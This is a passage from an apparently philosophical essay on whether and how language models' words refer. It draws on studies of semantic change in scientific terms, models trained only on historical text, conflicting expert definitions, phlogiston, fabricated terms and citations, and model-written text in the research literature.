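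A model that nobody updates is a harder case. Suppose a developer finished training one in 2005, and in 2007 it printed "Pluto is a planet". If its words refer in the way photocopied words do, the sentence keeps its 2005 meaning and is true, though misleading. If the model belongs to a speech community, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, it is more like an astronomer back from two years in Antarctica who hasn't heard about the vote. She speaks the same language as her colleagues, so if she says "Pluto is a planet", she says something false. The two accounts agree about "beech" but disagree about this sentence. Readers in 2007 would take "planet" in its new sense, which is a good practical reason to treat the answer as an error.

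### Detecting change in scientific texts

Most technical words change without a vote. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, tested whether a model's vectors can reveal such changes. They compared the titles and abstracts of astrophysics papers from 2010 and 2024, and of papers on speech and language processing from 2010 and 2020. SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, gave them a vector for every occurrence of a term, and so one cloud of vectors for each year. Their most successful measure of the distance between two clouds was

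$$T^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of the clouds and $\Sigma$ describes how the vectors spread out around them. A gap between the averages counts for more in a direction where the term's vectors normally vary little.

In astrophysics, experts judged that 133 of 498 candidate terms had changed in meaning. These included 15 of the 20 terms with the highest $T^2$, but only 2 of the 20 with the largest cosine distance between the averages. Random choice would find about 5. Ranking terms by how much their popularity had grown, which ignores context, also found 15. Among the terms that had changed, $T^2$ rose with popularity (a correlation of 0.65), so it may partly reflect popularity rather than change in meaning.

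A second expert in language processing labelled 215 of the terms under more detailed instructions and agreed with the first expert on 58 per cent of them. The second expert agreed on only 30 per cent of the terms that the first had marked as changed in meaning. Three language models matched the first expert on 59 to 61 per cent of a longer list, about as often as the second expert did.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from the question itself. Liu and colleagues' examples of change include "dark matter", which kept its label while astronomers' interpretation of it evolved. If the term refers to whatever is responsible for certain gravitational effects, astronomers could replace every theory about it without changing what it refers to. An expert could reasonably call that a change in belief, not in meaning. The method measures changes in a term's conceptual role, but its vectors can't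 distinguish a change in belief from a change in meaning, because new beliefs and new referents both put a word into new contexts.

Zichert and Simons (2026), in *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts*, review similar studies, including one that traced "virtual" particles through physics papers from 1924 to 2022. They warn that most current models risk projecting present-day meanings into older texts. They also note that scientists fix the meaning of concepts partly through instruments, diagrams and formulae, which a study of words alone leaves out.

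### Models trained only on old texts

One way to keep present-day meanings out is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They asked the model, TypewriterLM, to define nine words whose meanings changed during industrialisation. It defined "train" as a set of cars behind a locomotive, but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. For "matches", it gave an older sense to do with matching things and left out the kind that people strike. It defined "wheel" as a disc that a locomotive turns, which would have been too narrow in any period. None of the nine words is a scientific term, and Luo and colleagues present the answers only as a first exploration. The answers still suggest that a cut-off date doesn't give a model the usage of that date, since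 the corpus covers two centuries.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a language model trained on English text up to the end of 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that Talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current American president and sometimes James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. As with the number of planets, each answer fits a single period rather than blending the two.

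Later facts also get into old corpora. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The likely source is a series of mineral reports that the library's records date to 1882, the year the series began. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing old pages sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription. A later sense of a scientific term could enter an old corpus in the same ways.

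In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*. He then had it complete sentences about topics such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. The retrained model used spheres and epicycles in its explanations far more often than the original. Among the completions with such explanations, the proportion that clearly put the Earth at the centre changed relatively little, so the total number of Earth-centred completions rose mainly because these explanations had become more common.

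The extra training therefore affected how the model wrote about planets more directly than it affected which cosmology the model endorsed. The experiment doesn't show whether "planet" had recovered its old extension. To find out, De Bernardis would need to ask the model whether the Sun and the Moon are planets.

Starting from a modern model may itself be the problem. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that models trained from scratch on historical text kept historical periods more distinct than modern models with extra training did. Asking a modern model for old vocabulary also works poorly. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's version of the categories in Roget's 1911 thesaurus with the original. In the category for the right-hand side, Roget listed words like "dexter"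 and "starboard", while the model produced words for skill, such as "nimble". It produced no obsolete terms.

Researchers could test "planet" directly with ChronoGPT, one of the models that *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by then. By asking successive versions whether Pluto is a planet, researchers could see how soon after the vote the answer changed and whether older text delayed the change.

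### When experts define one term in several ways

*SciDef* (Kučera, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that scientists often define the same concept inconsistently. It collects 268 definitions from 75 papers, most of them about media bias. Researchers in that field also give similar concepts different names, such as "linguistic bias" and "bias by word choice".

Definitions of a term can differ in wording without differing in meaning. Kučera and colleagues had three people rate pairs of definitions from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). Two definitions of "publication bias" that differed only in phrasing scored 5. Two definitions of "task planning" scored 3. One described a complex process involving reasoning and coordination, and the other described generating a sequence of actions to reach a goal. A program that generates such a sequence without any coordination might fit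 the second definition but not the first.

The study measured how well models find definitions, not how much the definitions vary. The setup with the highest recall matched 86 per cent of the human-selected definitions, but it returned about 40 candidates per paper, while the benchmark averages fewer than four. Zichert and Simons describe a study that compared usage directly. In it, BERT's vectors for a term varied less across astrophysics articles than across sociology articles. This may be because astrophysicists use their terms more uniformly, but differences in topic or genre could have the same effect.

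What a model inherits from experts' definitions depends on whether they describe the same thing or set what a word applies to. Botanists may describe beeches in different ways, but they are all describing the same trees, so the model inherits one reference for "beech". A media researcher who writes "by bias we mean" is deciding what the word applies to in her own paper. A model trained on many such papers inherits several uses of "bias", and follows one of them if the surrounding text makes clear which is relevant.

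When researchers define a term differently and the context doesn't show whose definition is meant, a model may give a definition that none of them uses. Suppose one group of researchers defines media bias as coverage that favours a political party, and another defines it as coverage that an editor slants on purpose. A model could combine these into "coverage that an editor deliberately slants in favour of a party", which is stricter than either original. It excludes an article that favours a party by accident, which the first group would call biased, and an article deliberately slanted against vaccines, which the second group would call biased.

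A definition that a model blends from those of rival schools is a new proposal, though it looks like a report of expert opinion. It isn't inherited, because no expert uses the term that way. Researchers could detect such a blend by giving the model cases on which the published definitions disagree. If its answers follow one school throughout, the model has adopted that school's usage. If they change with the journal named in the prompt, it has kept several schools' usages. If they are stable but match no school, it is using a blend.

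### Phlogiston

Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, but no such substance exists. Burning takes oxygen out of the air. The word "phlogiston" had experts, textbooks and careful experiments behind it, which seem to be all that a chain of communication needs apart from a real substance at its start.

Some terms related to "phlogiston" may have referred to something real. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", because he thought it was air that had lost its phlogiston. On that description the term refers to nothing. But the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that some of Priestley's uses referred to oxygen, since he had collected and breathed oxygen. Evans's account gives a similar answer if we extend it from names to substances, because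 oxygen was the dominant source of Priestley's beliefs about the gas. Beliefs about phlogiston itself came from burning wood, rusting metal and much else, and no single substance was their source.

This unevenness carries over to a model trained on expert writing. If the model outputs "Priestley breathed dephlogisticated air", the sentence may well be true. But "wood releases phlogiston" isn't true, because nothing fits the word "phlogiston" and no expert's use of it connected it to anything.

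The training text does affect which words a model associates with "phlogiston". *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of historical science and patents, assumes that a model trained on modern text would place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other scientific terms, although earlier writers treated them as equally respectable. The study therefore used a model trained on historical text. A model trained only on the chemistry of 1770 would use "phlogiston" much as it used "acid". Nearly all its inferences involving the word would differ from a modern model's, but "phlogiston" would refer to nothing in the output of either.

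### Terms and citations that a model makes up

Suppose a model reports that a patient has "Tarnby's sign", a name no doctor has ever used. The name refers to nothing because nobody was trying to name anything, whereas chemists who used "phlogiston" were trying to name something that turned out not to exist. (Names that a model coins for real things, like "Marion Starlight", raise the separate question of whether coining a name requires an intention.) A reader who looks up "phlogiston" will learn what chemists believed and why they gave it up, but looking up "Tarnby's sign" will turn up nothing, or other text by models.

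Made-up citations are slightly different because most of their parts refer to real things. In the title of an invented paper on arthritis, "arthritis" still refers to arthritis, and the named author may be a real rheumatologist. But the citation as a whole refers to nothing, because it has to pick out one paper and no such paper exists. A citation that only gets the year wrong still refers to a real paper but is mistaken about it, like a false belief about Peano. Citations that combine one paper's author with another's title fall in between. If neither paper is clearly the dominant source, the citation probably refers to neither.

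A term that refers to nothing can also become part of the literature. Several published papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", which is not a technique. The phrase seems to have arisen when software digitised a page from the 1950s and joined words from neighbouring columns, and language models have since reproduced it. A history of use in scientific papers is therefore not enough for a term to refer, because somebody must at some point have used it for something.

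### Model-written text in the expert literature

As more researchers write with language models, later models will train on more text that earlier models produced. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words that people associate with language models. The table gives the percentage of articles that contain some of these words.

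| Word | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 28.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| delve | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| thus | 58.6 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

If models caused the whole increase in "underscores", they account for (22.8 − 0.8)/22.8, or about 97 per cent, of the articles that used it in 2025. Thelwall and Kousha make that assumption for the calculation but acknowledge that vocabulary also changes for other reasons. The increases also varied by field, with an average rise across all 80 words of 12 percentage points in the journal *Information* and 2 in *Universe*.

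These figures don't measure how much of the text models wrote. A researcher may have drafted an article and asked a model only to translate or polish it. The study also didn't track technical terms, since "underscores" and "enhance" don't name anything a scientist studies. A botanist who checks a polished draft is still the one using "beech". Translation is riskier, because the model chooses the English term and the author may not know English well enough to notice a bad choice. Thelwall and Kousha note that models' translations can introduce terms that aren't fully appropriate.

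### Can a communication chain run through models?

Suppose a student learns the word "pneumococcus" from a chatbot, which learned it from papers that other models had polished. If a model's words inherit their reference from the text it was trained on, the word's reference passes through all these models to the student. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the models' outputs are meaningless, the student can still refer to the bacterium, because she intends to use the word as doctors do, and their use doesn't depend on the chatbot. She can't rely on doctors' use in this way for "Tarnby's sign".

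When each author defines a term differently, its meaning is more easily lost as it is passed from one text to another. A trial report may define "response" as a fall of at least half in a patient's pain score. If a model's summary of the report omits this definition, readers will take "response" to mean any improvement, and the next model trained on the summary may use the word that way too.

Errors could also build up over generations of models, as they might have done with "Turnip". Suppose each new model trains mostly on the previous model's output, and replaces a share $e$ of the correct information about beeches with facts about elms. Suppose also that botanists write a share $h$ of each new training set. The share of the information under "beech" that really comes from beeches is then

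$$s_{n+1}=h+(1-h)(1-e)\,s_n$$

With $e=0.05$ and no new text from botanists, this share falls from 1 to below a half after 14 generations. If botanists supply a fifth of the text in each generation, it never falls below 0.83. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that every error favours elms and that nobody corrects any. But it shows why continuing contributions from botanists would matter more than a perfect first generation.

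Even if fewer than half the facts associated with "beech" came from beeches, the word would not automatically refer to elms, because Evans left "dominant source" vague and didn't define it by counting facts. On Michaelson's account, the present use of "Madagascar" probably began only when Dias sighted the island and applied the name to it. Models that exchange only text could, like Polo, spread a description that fits the wrong thing. The reference of "beech" would change when people took a model-written field guide into the woods, found elms that matched it, and kept calling them "beeches".
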